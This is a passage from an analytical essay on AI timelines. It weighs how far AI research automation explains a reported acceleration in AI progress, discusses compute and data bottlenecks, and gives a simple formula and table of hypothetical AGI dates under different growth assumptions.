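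Larger training runs seem to account for little of the change in dates. METR's report was the biggest single influence on the change, and METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. More compute had been a reasonable explanation in the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos model scored unusually well. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have made a one-off increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use.

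Compute for experiments may still explain a large part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, tripling progress would take 7.4 times as much labour if experiment compute stayed fixed, but only three times as much if experiment compute also tripled.

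After this adjustment, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Half of METR's central estimate would be a speed-up of about 1.45, rather than 1.7. The adjustment is plausible because Anthropic's computing capacity has grown rapidly, though we can't tell from total capacity how much went to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly report how they allocate compute, which could help settle the question.

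### What could hold progress back

The most immediate obstacle is compute for experiments, since researchers sped up by AI may soon have to wait for chips. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Even without a hard limit, AI has to speed up research by more and more just to maintain the new pace of progress, because ideas become harder to find.

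Data is a bigger problem for work that lacks clear answers, which a program can't easily score. Redwood Research had expected time horizons on easily checked tasks to be about 4 times longer than on METR's tasks, but the difference appears to be 20 times. AI may therefore be advancing more unevenly than its coding results suggest.

Some work also takes a long time to test. If a business decision takes six months to show results, an AI can learn from at most two rounds of decisions a year, however many chips it has. Running many trials at once gives it more examples but doesn't shorten each round.

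The need for real-world testing is a stronger objection to early AGI than to early automation of AI research, where many experiments finish within days. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive well before AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. That researcher could then shorten the gap by finding methods that learn from fewer examples, so there is reason to expect a delay, but its length is uncertain.

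Forecasters still disagree widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while many sceptics remain unconvinced by the METR report.

### How far the date moves

A simple formula shows which assumptions matter most:

years until AGI = ln(M) / ln(G)

M is the effective compute AGI needs, as a multiple of Astra's, and G is the annual growth in effective compute. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is about 600 times Astra's effective compute. The table starts from Astra's release in September 2026 and also shows requirements ten times lower and ten times higher than this anchor.

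| Annual growth | 60× Astra | 600× Astra | 6,000× Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4×, efficiency 6× | December 2027 | September 2028 | June 2029 |
| Compute 2.5×, efficiency 6× | March 2028 | January 2029 | December 2029 |
| Compute 2.5×, efficiency 3.3× | August 2028 | October 2029 | November 2030 |
| First row, with progress 1.7 times as fast | June 2027 | November 2027 | April 2028 |

These dates show how the assumptions interact. They aren't forecasts, because nobody knows whether 600 is close to the right multiple. In the first row, a tenfold higher requirement delays AGI by about nine months. Slowing compute growth from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year delays it by four months if efficiency keeps improving at the same rate. If efficiency slows in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, the delay is about a year.

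How much compute AGI requires is the largest uncertainty, because the estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. With 6-fold efficiency gains, they range from levels Astra has already passed to 2 billion times its effective compute. Reaching the highest estimate would take nearly seven years at the growth rate in the first row and over ten at the rate in the third. Each tenfold difference would add more time once growth slows, almost two years at the post-2030 rates used earlier.

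The rate of efficiency gains affects both how far Astra has already come and how fast later models will improve. If efficiency has grown 3-fold a year and continues to do so, developers reach the medium-horizon anchor in December 2030, compared with August 2027 if the rate is 10-fold.

The AI Futures Project has also had difficulty choosing a requirement. Its original model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that it is unclear what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. Several of the November methods avoid a FLOP requirement by extending the trend in AI's contribution to research, but they depend on a recent acceleration, measured mainly at one company, continuing.
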